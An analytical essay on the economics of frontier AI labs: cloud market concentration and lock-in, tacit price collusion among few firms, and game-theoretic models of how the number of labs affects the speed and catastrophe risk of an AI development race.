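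Businesses spent a little over $23 billion on cloud infrastructure in 2015 and $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 29 times as much on an annual basis. If entry costs had stayed the same, Cournot's model would predict room for roughly five times as many firms, but the number of large providers fell from four to three. This fits Sutton's theory, in which the cost of competing rises with the size of the market. In Synergy Research Group's *Big Four Still Dominate in Q1 as Cloud Market Growth Exceeds 50%* (2016), the analyst John Dinsdale said that most of the market required "huge scale, a broad footprint, very deep pockets". The 20 providers ranked below the top four were growing by an average of 41% a year at the time, but most were losing share.

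But the cloud market is less concentrated than the phrase "three players" suggests. The 2026 shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,360, equivalent to seven equal firms, whereas business spending on AI models is as concentrated as a market of two or three equal firms. Measured shares also depend on what counts as cloud. Gartner (2019) measured only rented infrastructure and gave Amazon 47.8% of the 2018 market, with Alibaba third. Synergy's wider measure put Amazon at just over 34% in autumn 2018. According to a footnote to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, the firm also changed how it treated Microsoft at one point, so small movements in the table mean little.

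Cloud margins are high, although Amodei told Patel that they are "not astronomical". Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 35% a year earlier and 25% in 2016. Google's cloud business had a margin of 36%, up from 24% a year earlier. Microsoft does not report a separate profit for Azure. Anthropic's margin in the same quarter was 15%, even before deducting share-based pay.

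Operating margins make a fast-growing cloud company look more profitable than its cash flow does, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life. A company that buys $6 billion of servers expected to last six years pays the full amount upfront but records only $1 billion of cost in the first year. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever in the third quarter, yet the whole company's free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion, mainly because of spending on AI. Whether the cloud companies' current profits are real depends partly on how long AI chips stay useful and on whether labs keep paying to rent them.

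### How clouds keep their customers

Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that built expensive infrastructure, including railways, electricity and telecoms, and found that only cloud computing and chip manufacturing had avoided thin margins. Cloud computing did so even though renting out computers by the hour seems to offer no protection from price competition. In March 2014, Google cut its cloud prices by 32%, and Amazon announced its own cuts the next day. Narayanan and Kapur credit managed services, charges for moving data out and committed-spend agreements for keeping cloud margins from becoming thin.

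A managed service is software, such as a database, that the cloud company runs for the customer. A business that rents a plain server can install the same software on a server elsewhere, but one whose applications depend on a database that only Amazon offers has to rewrite and retest them before it can leave. This work grows with every application the business adds, and the price of the service doesn't include it.

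Fortune (2016) noted that most clouds let customers bring data in free but charged them "egress fees" to take it out. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes to another cloud costs $50,000, which a large company could easily afford once. But a company that keeps its data in one cloud and analyses it in another might move that much every month and pay $600,000 a year. The fees therefore discourage using two clouds together even more than they discourage leaving.

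Committed-spend agreements give a discount to customers who promise to spend a certain amount. Suppose a company uses cloud services listed at $10 million a year and pays $9 million because it gets 10% off for committing to the full amount. If it moves $2 million of that work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays its original provider $8 million for the rest. The move saves money only if the rival charges less than $1 million for the $2 million of work.

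Size also lowers the large clouds' costs, because they can spread spending on the design of chips, networks and software over far more customers. In Synergy Research Group's *The Leading Cloud Providers Increase Their Market Share Again* (2018), Dinsdale said that the need for scale was forcing most providers outside the top five into niches or particular regions. Cloud companies have benefited from scale as a barrier to new competitors, as well as from the other three mechanisms, which help them keep existing customers.

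### The British investigation

The CMA, the UK competition authority that looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, also investigated the cloud market and published its final decision in July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA blamed the low switching rate on egress fees and technical differences between clouds. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms weakened its rivals by making software such as Windows Server more expensive to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud. It did not find that committed-spend agreements were harming competition.

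The group concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had for several years earned returns above their cost of capital, which is the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. Comparing returns with the cost of capital is a better test of market power than an operating margin, because it accounts for the large sums invested in data centres. The group estimated that if weak competition raised prices by 5%, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

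The decision imposed no remedies. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let it set rules for their conduct, and suggested that it begin in early 2026. Both companies disputed the findings. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' clouds should come under its rules for digital "gatekeepers".

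Egress fees had already begun to fall. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging them to customers who were leaving their clouds entirely. The change didn't cover customers who wanted to use two clouds side by side, but in September 2025 Google dropped the charge for them too in Britain and the EU. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans switching fees. The need to rewrite software that relies on one cloud's database is harder for regulators to remove, since the differences between clouds often come from features that customers wanted.

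### New clouds for AI

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner and now rents out Nvidia chips, mostly to AI developers. Its quarterly cloud revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, and it joined the ten largest providers. By the third quarter of 2026 it had 2% of the market, or very roughly $3.4 billion. Oracle rose from 3% to 4% in a year, and SpaceX entered the rankings at 3%. Synergy now also counts Anthropic as a cloud provider, with 2%.

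These companies entered the part of the market where customers depended least on the established clouds. A lab that wants thousands of chips for a training run has little use for most managed services, and its engineers can move its software to another provider. Demand was also growing too fast for the large clouds to meet. Revenue from renting out AI chips was rising by more than 200% a year in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*.

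Newcomers can gain share in a fast-growing market even if no customers switch providers. Cloud spending grew 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so about 35% of the spending in that quarter was new. Amazon lost three percentage points of market share while its cloud revenue rose 39%. Likewise, Anthropic could overtake OpenAI among businesses largely by winning new spending, so the change in their shares doesn't prove that customers can easily leave.

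New entrants have not yet lowered profits in cloud computing, although Amodei's argument suggests they should. Amazon's and Google's margins rose in the same year the new companies gained ground. His argument would apply once supply caught up with demand, but by then the newcomers could be in serious trouble. Dinsdale told Haranas that many of them would find profitability "a huge challenge" and that he expected consolidation. Some also depend on very few customers, as SpaceX does on Anthropic.

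The newcomers have taken little market share from the top three, whose combined share fell from 63% to about 61% in a year. Most of the newcomers were already rich or could borrow against contracts with labs. A new frontier lab would have neither advantage unless it found a sponsor.

### Switching clouds and switching models

Amodei called cloud "very undifferentiated" and expects AI labs to do at least as well because their models differ more. But cloud providers earn high margins on similar services mainly because customers find it difficult to leave, and a distinctive model doesn't automatically give a lab the same protection. If Claude is better than GPT at a company's work, the company will pay extra for Claude until a better GPT comes out. It can then leave unless something other than model quality keeps it there.

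Very little keeps customers from switching between AI models. Narayanan and Kapur point to routing tools, which accept requests in one standard format and translate them for each lab's model. A developer who uses one can change models by editing a single setting. Amazon's Bedrock service does something similar for large companies, offering more than a hundred models under one contract, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. The number of tokens Bedrock processes grew nearly 17-fold in a year. In *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon executive Ruba Borno said that customers choose different models for different kinds of work.

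Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects six to eight models to be capable of at least 95% of AI work within two or three years, and most customers to use several. Amazon benefits if customers can swap models freely without leaving its cloud, although its stake in Anthropic gives it some interest in the opposite outcome.

Market shares have moved much faster in AI than in cloud. OpenAI's share of business spending on AI roughly halved in two years, while Amazon's share of the cloud market has changed by five percentage points in eleven years. New spending explains part of the difference, but switching is also easy for the many businesses that already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

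Agents could make switching models harder, because a routing tool redirects a request to another model but does not rebuild an agent's instructions, software permissions, memory and tests. The economic consultancy Fideres argues that such ties to the first model a business chooses accumulate until a rival has to be dramatically better to justify switching. It also gives the counterargument that AI could do the rebuilding itself.

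A hypothetical company spends $1 million a year on a model and has built 200 workflows around it. A rival offers equal quality for 20% less, which would save the company $200,000 a year. If an engineer paid $1,000 a day needs two days to convert and test each workflow, the move costs $400,000 and takes two years to pay for itself. If AI tools cut the work to a quarter of a day per workflow, the move costs $50,000 and pays for itself in three months. Better models therefore weaken the lock-in that labs might build, at least where a company can test the results. For work such as legal advice or strategy, where quality is hard to judge even afterwards, Narayanan and Kapur expect customers to stay with a supplier they trust.

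Some evidence suggests that suppliers are building these ties, but there is less evidence that customers are already locked in. Amazon has launched a preview of a managed agent service that runs on OpenAI's technology, but it has also released free tools for building agents that can run on any provider's computers. OpenAI's store for customised chatbots failed to create lasting lock-in, and Narayanan and Kapur think the plugins for Claude are still too thin to do so. Fideres reports that the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from around 85% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, which could reflect either lock-in or better products.

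Amodei himself gave a reason to doubt that products will hold customers for long. He told Patel that any product suits only a certain range of model capabilities and risks becoming irrelevant as models improve. He therefore expects direct access to models to remain an important business, and customers can switch most easily in that part of the market. Cloud databases and storage services changed slowly enough that customers could build around them for a decade. AI agents may not become as hard to replace until they change that slowly too.

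Stored data already ties customers more strongly, but mostly to companies other than the labs. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said that customers want AI to run close to their data and that most of that data is already on Amazon's cloud. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point applies equally to Microsoft. According to Fideres, Microsoft's Copilot assistant works with live documents across Windows, Teams and Office, while rival assistants that connect to these programs can mostly just read from them. A business could replace the model inside Copilot without its employees noticing, but replacing Office would disrupt nearly all their work.

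## When a few rivals hold back without an agreement

Even companies without the lock-in that protects cloud providers can earn good margins if none of them cuts prices. They don't need an agreement, as long as each expects that a price cut would start a price war and cost it more than it gained. Economists call this tacit collusion. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, point out that "tacit coordination" would be a better legal term, since the firms may never communicate.

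### What stops a firm from undercutting

Bertrand's model has a single round of pricing, so rivals cannot punish a firm for cutting its price. Suppose instead that three labs sell identical models year after year at the same high price and share $12 billion of annual profit equally. One lab could charge slightly less, take every customer and earn the whole $12 billion for a year. Its rivals would then cut their prices to cost and keep them there, and no lab would make a profit again.

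The lab's choice depends on its discount factor, the value it puts today on a dollar of profit one period later. At a discount factor of 0.6, earning $4 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion today (4 divided by 1 − 0.6), less than the $12 billion from undercutting, so the lab undercuts. At 0.7 it is worth $13.3 billion, so the lab keeps its price where it is. With a fourth lab in the market, each would earn only $3 billion a year, worth $10 billion at 0.7, and the lab would undercut for the $12 billion.

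In general, n equal firms can keep prices high if their discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n. This minimum is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.80 for five.

Ordinary interest rates rarely push the discount factor that low. Five firms would fail to hold back only if the interest rate exceeded 25% per period. In a fast-moving industry, uncertainty about whether the later profits will exist matters more than interest rates. Ivaldi and colleagues show that market growth raises the effective discount factor, because a price war then destroys larger future profits. The risk that a new technology will displace the existing firms lowers the effective discount factor.

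If the discount factor is 0.95, the market grows 10% a year and there is a 30% chance each year that a new technology destroys everyone's position, the effective factor is 0.95 × 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.73, and at most three firms could hold their price. This limit depends heavily on the 30% figure, which nobody can estimate well. At 20% the effective factor is 0.84, enough for six firms, and at 40% it is 0.63, enough for only two.

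The example also gives the undercutting firm a full year before its rivals respond. A faster response makes undercutting much less attractive:

| Time rivals take to respond | Effective discount factor | Most equal firms that could hold the price |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.54 | 2 |
| One year | 0.73 | 3 |
| Three months | 0.92 | 13 |
| One month | 0.97 | 38 |

So the formula does not by itself set a limit of three or four labs. It also assumes that the firms have identical products and costs, that any of them has enough capacity to serve the whole market, that everyone notices a price cut, and that no new firm enters. Even if these assumptions hold, the formula shows only that a high price could last. The same firms might instead compete fiercely every year, and Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory can't predict which will happen.

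### Markets in the laboratory

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reports experiments in which participants acted as firms in Cournot markets, choosing how much to produce. There was some collusion in markets with two firms, while output in markets with three tended to match the prediction of Cournot's model. In markets with four or five, firms never colluded and usually produced at least as much as the model predicts.

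Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) reviewed earlier experiments and ran two new ones with 368 participants for *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*. They found that collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four, whether firms chose prices or quantities and whether or not they were equal. Earlier studies had not established a difference between three firms and four.

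Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let participants play for 1,200 rounds, far more than the usual few dozen. With that much time, pairs gradually learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

It is less clear why the number of firms matters. Adding a firm makes coordination harder, but it also changes how much each firm gains by cheating. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) separated the two effects. Over 20 rounds in standard markets, pairs of firms produced 2% more than the Cournot model predicts, while groups of four produced 30% more. The study then changed the payoffs so that each firm's profits from colluding, competing and cheating didn't depend on the number of firms. With those payoffs, average output was within 2% of the prediction for two, three and four firms.

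Pairs in the redesigned markets still chose collusive quantities more often than groups of four did, in 5.8 of the 20 rounds compared with 3.0. But the pairs' choices were also more scattered, so their average profits were no higher. Hanaki and Masiliūnas concluded that regulators should worry more about firms' incentives than about their number. For AI, that would mean examining what a lab gains by undercutting its rivals before considering how many labs there are.

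*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that firms in price-setting markets earned more when they could talk to each other, however many firms there were, and that medium-sized groups gained the most from talking. Four firms that can't coordinate silently might therefore manage it if they can talk.

The participants in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's study earned about €14 each for 75 minutes in a laboratory. AI executives have years to study their rivals and much more at stake, so they might coordinate better. But their products also change every few months, a complication these experiments left out. The European Commission's merger decisions suggest a similar limit on how many firms can coordinate outside the laboratory. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, found that the Commission considered tacit collusion rare and largely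 confined to markets with two firms of similar size. However, this is evidence of what a regulator believed, and tacit collusion is hard to detect.

### How well frontier labs fit the conditions

Some features of the AI industry make price restraint easier. Labs publish list prices and can change them within a day, so a rival can answer an open price cut almost immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete in several markets, including model access, coding tools and chatbot subscriptions, and either could respond to a price cut in one market by cutting prices in all of them. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms are alone in one market and share another with a third firm. The two can hold prices in both markets at a discount factor of 0.60, although the second market alone would require 0.67.

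Secret discounts are harder for rivals to respond to. Large customers negotiate their own terms and supply most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a lab could win a lot of business by offering a few of them lower prices. The lab that lost a customer might not know whether its rival had cut the price, released a better model or been lucky.

Ivaldi and colleagues describe how two firms could cope with this uncertainty. Whenever either firm unexpectedly loses its sales, both start a price war, and after a fixed time they return to the high price. The war has to be long enough to deter cheating. Because bad luck can also wipe out a firm's sales, the firms sometimes start a price war when neither has cheated. If bad luck alone wipes out sales more than half the time, the firms can't sustain the high price, however patient they are.

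Large buyers can also make undercutting more tempting by placing bigger orders less often. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk for this reason. A multi-year AI contract has a similar effect, because the lab that loses it may have to wait years for another chance to win that customer.

Differences in quality also make it harder for labs to hold back. Suppose two labs have costs of $4 per task, and customers will pay $10 for one lab's model and $12 for the other's better one. If the labs split the market equally at those prices, the better lab makes $8 on each task it sells. In a price war, it could charge just under $6 and take every customer, still making almost $2 per task. A price war therefore hurts the better lab less than it would hurt one of two equal labs, so the better lab needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to hold back, the same as each of three equal labs would.

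The labs could reduce this problem by letting the better lab have more customers. With about 57% of the market, that lab would hold back at a discount factor of 0.57. But the leading frontier lab often changes within months, and the labs would have to settle on new market shares each time without discussing them.

A lab with very few customers has the least to lose by undercutting its rivals. If a firm with market share s could win the whole market by undercutting, it will hold back only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. SpaceXAI, with 2.2% of token spending in Ramp's sample, would need a discount factor of about 0.98. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares, because they usually reflect differences in cost or quality. Still, a small lab with a rich parent company is a good candidate for what competition lawyers call a maverick, a firm that won't hold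 back when its rivals do.

Ivaldi and colleagues treat entry barriers, frequent interaction and innovation as the decisive factors in whether firms collude, and they consider collusion unlikely to be a serious concern in markets driven by innovation. AI is such a market. But in their model of innovation, firms can lose everything, whereas no lab in the leading group has dropped out since 2024. A 30% yearly risk of being wiped out may therefore be too high an estimate, unless automated research lets one lab get far ahead of the others.

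Rapid growth makes it easier for rivals to keep holding back. If the whole market's profits grew 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter of 2026, even a 50% risk of ruin each quarter would leave an effective discount factor of 0.95 × 1.47 × 0.5 = 0.70, enough for three firms to hold back. That figure is only illustrative, since the formula assumes that such growth continues forever and attracts no new competitors.

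During a computing shortage, a lab with no spare chips can't take its rivals' customers, but it also can't punish a rival by flooding the market. Scarcity alone keeps prices up, so high margins during a shortage are not evidence of tacit coordination, and falling prices once chips become plentiful would not prove that coordination had broken down.

### Competition from cheaper models

The theory supports Narayanan and Kapur's doubts about price collusion if models just below the frontier are good substitutes for the best ones. In a version with two firms, an outsider sometimes enters for one period and sells at cost. If the outsider enters half the time, the two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep the price high, compared with 0.50 when there is no outsider. If it enters every period, they can't keep the price high at all. Cheap open-weight models resemble this last case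 because they are always on sale.

These models are not perfect substitutes, however. Suppose a task costs $2 to run on a frontier model, a cheaper model does it for $1, and a customer thinks the frontier model's result is worth $5 more. If the frontier labs all held back, they could charge this customer up to $6 before the cheaper model became the better deal, for a profit of up to $4. Competition among them would bring the price down to about $2. If the quality difference shrinks until it is worth only $2 to the customer, the most they could charge falls to $3 and the possible profit to $1.

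Narayanan and Kapur's argument is therefore strongest for routine work, where customers care least about having the best model. It is weaker for difficult coding tasks. Businesses still spend far more on closed models than on open-weight ones, which suggests that many of them think closed models are worth the extra money. For difficult tasks, secret discounts, frequent changes in quality and the price falls of October 2026 are better reasons than Narayanan and Kapur's argument to doubt that labs will hold back.

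They expect labs to succeed in locking customers in, and if that happens, their conclusion might need revising. When few customers will switch, a lab gains less by undercutting its rivals, but the rivals also find it harder to punish a lab that does. Ivaldi and colleagues consider the overall effect of customer loyalty on collusion ambiguous.

### Holding prices while racing on research

Labs that stopped competing on price could still compete on research. Economists use the term semicollusion for markets where firms hold back in one respect and compete in another. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009) gives the example of ocean shipping, where companies on most major routes formed cartels known as conferences. Members generally charged the same rates but competed by sailing more often, making faster voyages and using different sizes of ship. European competition law allowed these agreements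 until October 2008. Because the agreements were explicit, they are poor evidence that firms can coordinate without one, but they show that rivalry can continue after price competition stops.

A higher price can even intensify the rivalry, because each customer becomes more valuable. Steen and Sørgard start from a model in which firms win customers by advertising. In a simple version, a firm's share of sales equals its share of all advertising. The same calculation works for research. Suppose three labs earn a combined $90 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each lab's share of that money equals its share of research spending. If the other two labs each spend $20 billion on research, the third does best by spending $20 billion too, which leaves it with $10 billion.

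In this example, if the labs stop competing on price and their combined earnings double to $180 billion, each will double its research spending to $40 billion and still keep more than before, $20 billion. If they all held research at $20 billion, each would keep $40 billion. But a lab that spent $45 billion while the others held back would keep about $50 billion, so the labs could not count on one another's restraint.

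Norway's cement industry shows how costly this can become. Its three producers had a domestic price cartel from 1927, and each one's share of sales depended on its share of the industry's capacity. To sell more, a producer had to build more capacity, so all three raced to expand. By the early 1960s they were so dissatisfied with the lack of coordination that they saw large benefits in a full merger. German coal producers followed a similar rule in the 1920s and ended up with about 25% more capacity than they used even at the peak of the boom.

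Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, assume that firms can coordinate prices in the short run while competing through long-run investment. Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion*, argue that anyone assessing price collusion has to include its effect on rivalry in capacity or research. Firms sometimes spend so much on that rivalry that they would have earned more by competing on price. Steen and Sørgard stress that this is not a general rule. In the three-lab example, the firms do gain.

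Price is easier to coordinate than research because firms can see it and change it quickly. A lab can keep a research project secret for a long time, and its rivals may need many more months to catch up after they discover it. If that took two years, only two firms could hold back in the earlier example, instead of three. Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion on research very unlikely because firms can't easily monitor one another, results are uncertain and projects take a long time.

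Punishment may also come too late. Ivaldi and colleagues make this point about factories, which a firm can build before its rivals react and which then last for decades. A research breakthrough could give a lab an even more lasting advantage, especially if the lab used its new model to speed up further research. Its rivals could spend more in response, but they could not undo the discovery.

An outside rule can sometimes limit competition that firms can't limit themselves. The United States banned television advertising for tobacco in 1970, and Steen and Sørgard cite evidence that the companies' profits then rose. One interpretation is that the companies had kept prices high while spending heavily to take customers from one another, and the ban let them all stop that spending at once.

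## How the number of labs affects the speed and safety of development

Racing to develop AI is expensive, and faster development may raise the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every lab, including those that held back. Frontier labs might therefore gain from an outside limit on their research race. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of this problem. Most predict that development would be slower and safer with fewer labs, but the size of the effect varies between models.

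### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing once to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

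Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times its safety level, s. The extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the expected loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety. Adding teams therefore lowers safety, because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

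Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows every capability, the leader's lead limits how much safety it can afford, because any more would tempt the runner-up to cut corners and overtake it. At e = 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead causes a disaster 80% of the time. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

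| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A single team would have nobody to beat and would choose full safety.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams mean more danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners. If skill also matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak team is less likely to win. For example, when the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting (μ) is 5 and the enmity between teams (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

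Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reached a similar result by assuming that developers copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but may lose everything in a setback. When a large prize is close, two developers would do better if both were safe, provided the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But unsafe development spreads unless that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development therefore spreads against the developers' common interest when the chance is between 33% and 78%. More developers widen this range, because a single unsafe one is enough to beat all the safe ones.

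### Dividing a fixed supply of resources

In these models, each new team brings its own skills and equipment. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it succeeds. With more firms, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

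Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size beyond which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Racing can make sense for a firm that expects a rival to build AGI anyway, since if it stayed out it would face the danger with no chance at the prize. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. The economists concluded that mergers, limits on resources or the entry of a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances.

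Assuming a fixed supply of chips is reasonable during a shortage, when a new lab can get chips only if other users go without. The assumption is less realistic over several years, because investment in a new lab also pays for more chip production.

### Gan's race among three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much the number of labs might matter during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that each lab divides its computing among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Safety gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses a constant share for capability research.

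Computing doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff. The monthly danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. One year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. Delay is valuable because labs learn more before they reach the most dangerous stages. If they learned nothing in that time, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down.

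A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a lab's odds, so a lab that finishes a year before two equally matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

Suppose three labs could all finish one month earlier, and that this would add V to the danger. Each lab would get its money sooner, which is worth 0.25%, but its chance of winning the prize would not change. A common rule would therefore slow all three labs if V was more than 0.25%.

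A lab acting alone also gains 0.25% by finishing a month earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning, or 2.75% in total. Its own speed adds only a third as much danger, V/3, and it ignores the equal danger it imposes on each of its two rivals. It slows down only if V/3 is more than 2.75%, which means V must be more than about 8.3%. A month's delay must therefore add 33 times as much safety for three racing labs to accept it as it would under a common rule.

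| | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs whose speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
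| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs contains assumptions. Gan took the three labs, the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing on capability research, and set the importance of finishing first so that three labs would spend exactly that share. The other rows contain the results, which show how much the outcome changes when the number of labs or the rules change.

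The estimate of 69 months is especially fragile because it requires computing to quadruple every year for almost six years, while the total power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Labs can finish with 0.06% of their computing only because computing grows about 2,900-fold in that time. By the end, this share is about three and a half times the computing that racing labs spend on capability research at the start.

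The size of the benefit also depends on how dangerous AI is. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that probability is 75% at full speed, but by only 21 points, to 3.8%, if it is 25%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, though for catastrophe in general and not for this scenario. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, no assumed value of finishing first makes three labs spend exactly half of their computing on research, because they would spend more than half even without a contest for the prize.

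### What makes the labs hurry

Labs race partly to win the prize and partly because they ignore the danger to their rivals, and the two reasons reinforce each other. If speed no longer affected the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If labs still competed for the prize but each took into account all the danger from its own research, the probability would fall to 33%.

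Finishing first matters less if customers can easily switch to a better model that comes out later. When Gan made the contest half as sensitive to speed, the takeoff lasted 29.4 months and the risk fell to 49%. With twice the sensitivity, labs put as much computing as they could into research, and the risk rose to 81%. Customer lock-in could therefore make the oligopoly more profitable and the race more dangerous. Coordination on prices could have the same effect if it made the prize larger. When Gan raised the prize from half of the industry's value to three-quarters, the risk also rose to 81%.

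Safety research reduces risk less when labs are racing, because they respond to it by speeding up. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing for safety, racing labs would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. If labs did the same amount of safety research under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring. Rivals can even speed up when one lab slows down a little, if the prize is small enough compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

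Open publication could achieve much more. If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, all the labs would advance together and none could win the prize by being early. A lab that slowed down would also slow the whole industry, so each would have as much reason to hold back as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall well short of this because labs would delay releases and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use whatever was published.

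### What one fewer lab changes

In Gan's calculation, cutting the number of labs from five to three lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, and going from three to two lowers it by another 22. The first change is small because five labs have such a strong incentive to race that they would stay near full speed even if it were much weaker. A lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes a danger of at least 10.6% when there are four labs, 8.3% when there are three and 5.0% when there are two.

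These figures assume that the total danger depends on how fast the labs go but not on how many there are, so each of two labs creates half of it and each of five labs creates a fifth. If each lab instead creates a fixed amount of danger, removing a lab lowers the total directly but does less to slow the others. Under Gan's formula, going from three labs to two then lowers the threshold only from 8.3% to 7.5%. The total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five labs.

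A lone lab has no rivals to compete with or endanger. In the first version, it would choose the same pace as under the common rule, taking 69 months with a 6% risk. In the second, Gan's formulas imply 55 months and a risk of about 4%.

### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so it cannot react when a rival speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances separately at a constant speed g, below 1. A disaster becomes possible only once either firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. It can then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

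Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. If the rate of disasters beyond the safe level is a constant λ, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace and racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by slowing down alone.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
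- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing no longer is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. When the danger is low, a firm can guarantee itself at least the profit from mutual racing. That is more than it would earn if both firms held back, so it has no reason to hold back.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and both then race. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Above the upper cutoff, such a slowdown benefits the leader even if the rival never slows, because the leader alone determines how far capabilities exceed safety while the rival is behind.

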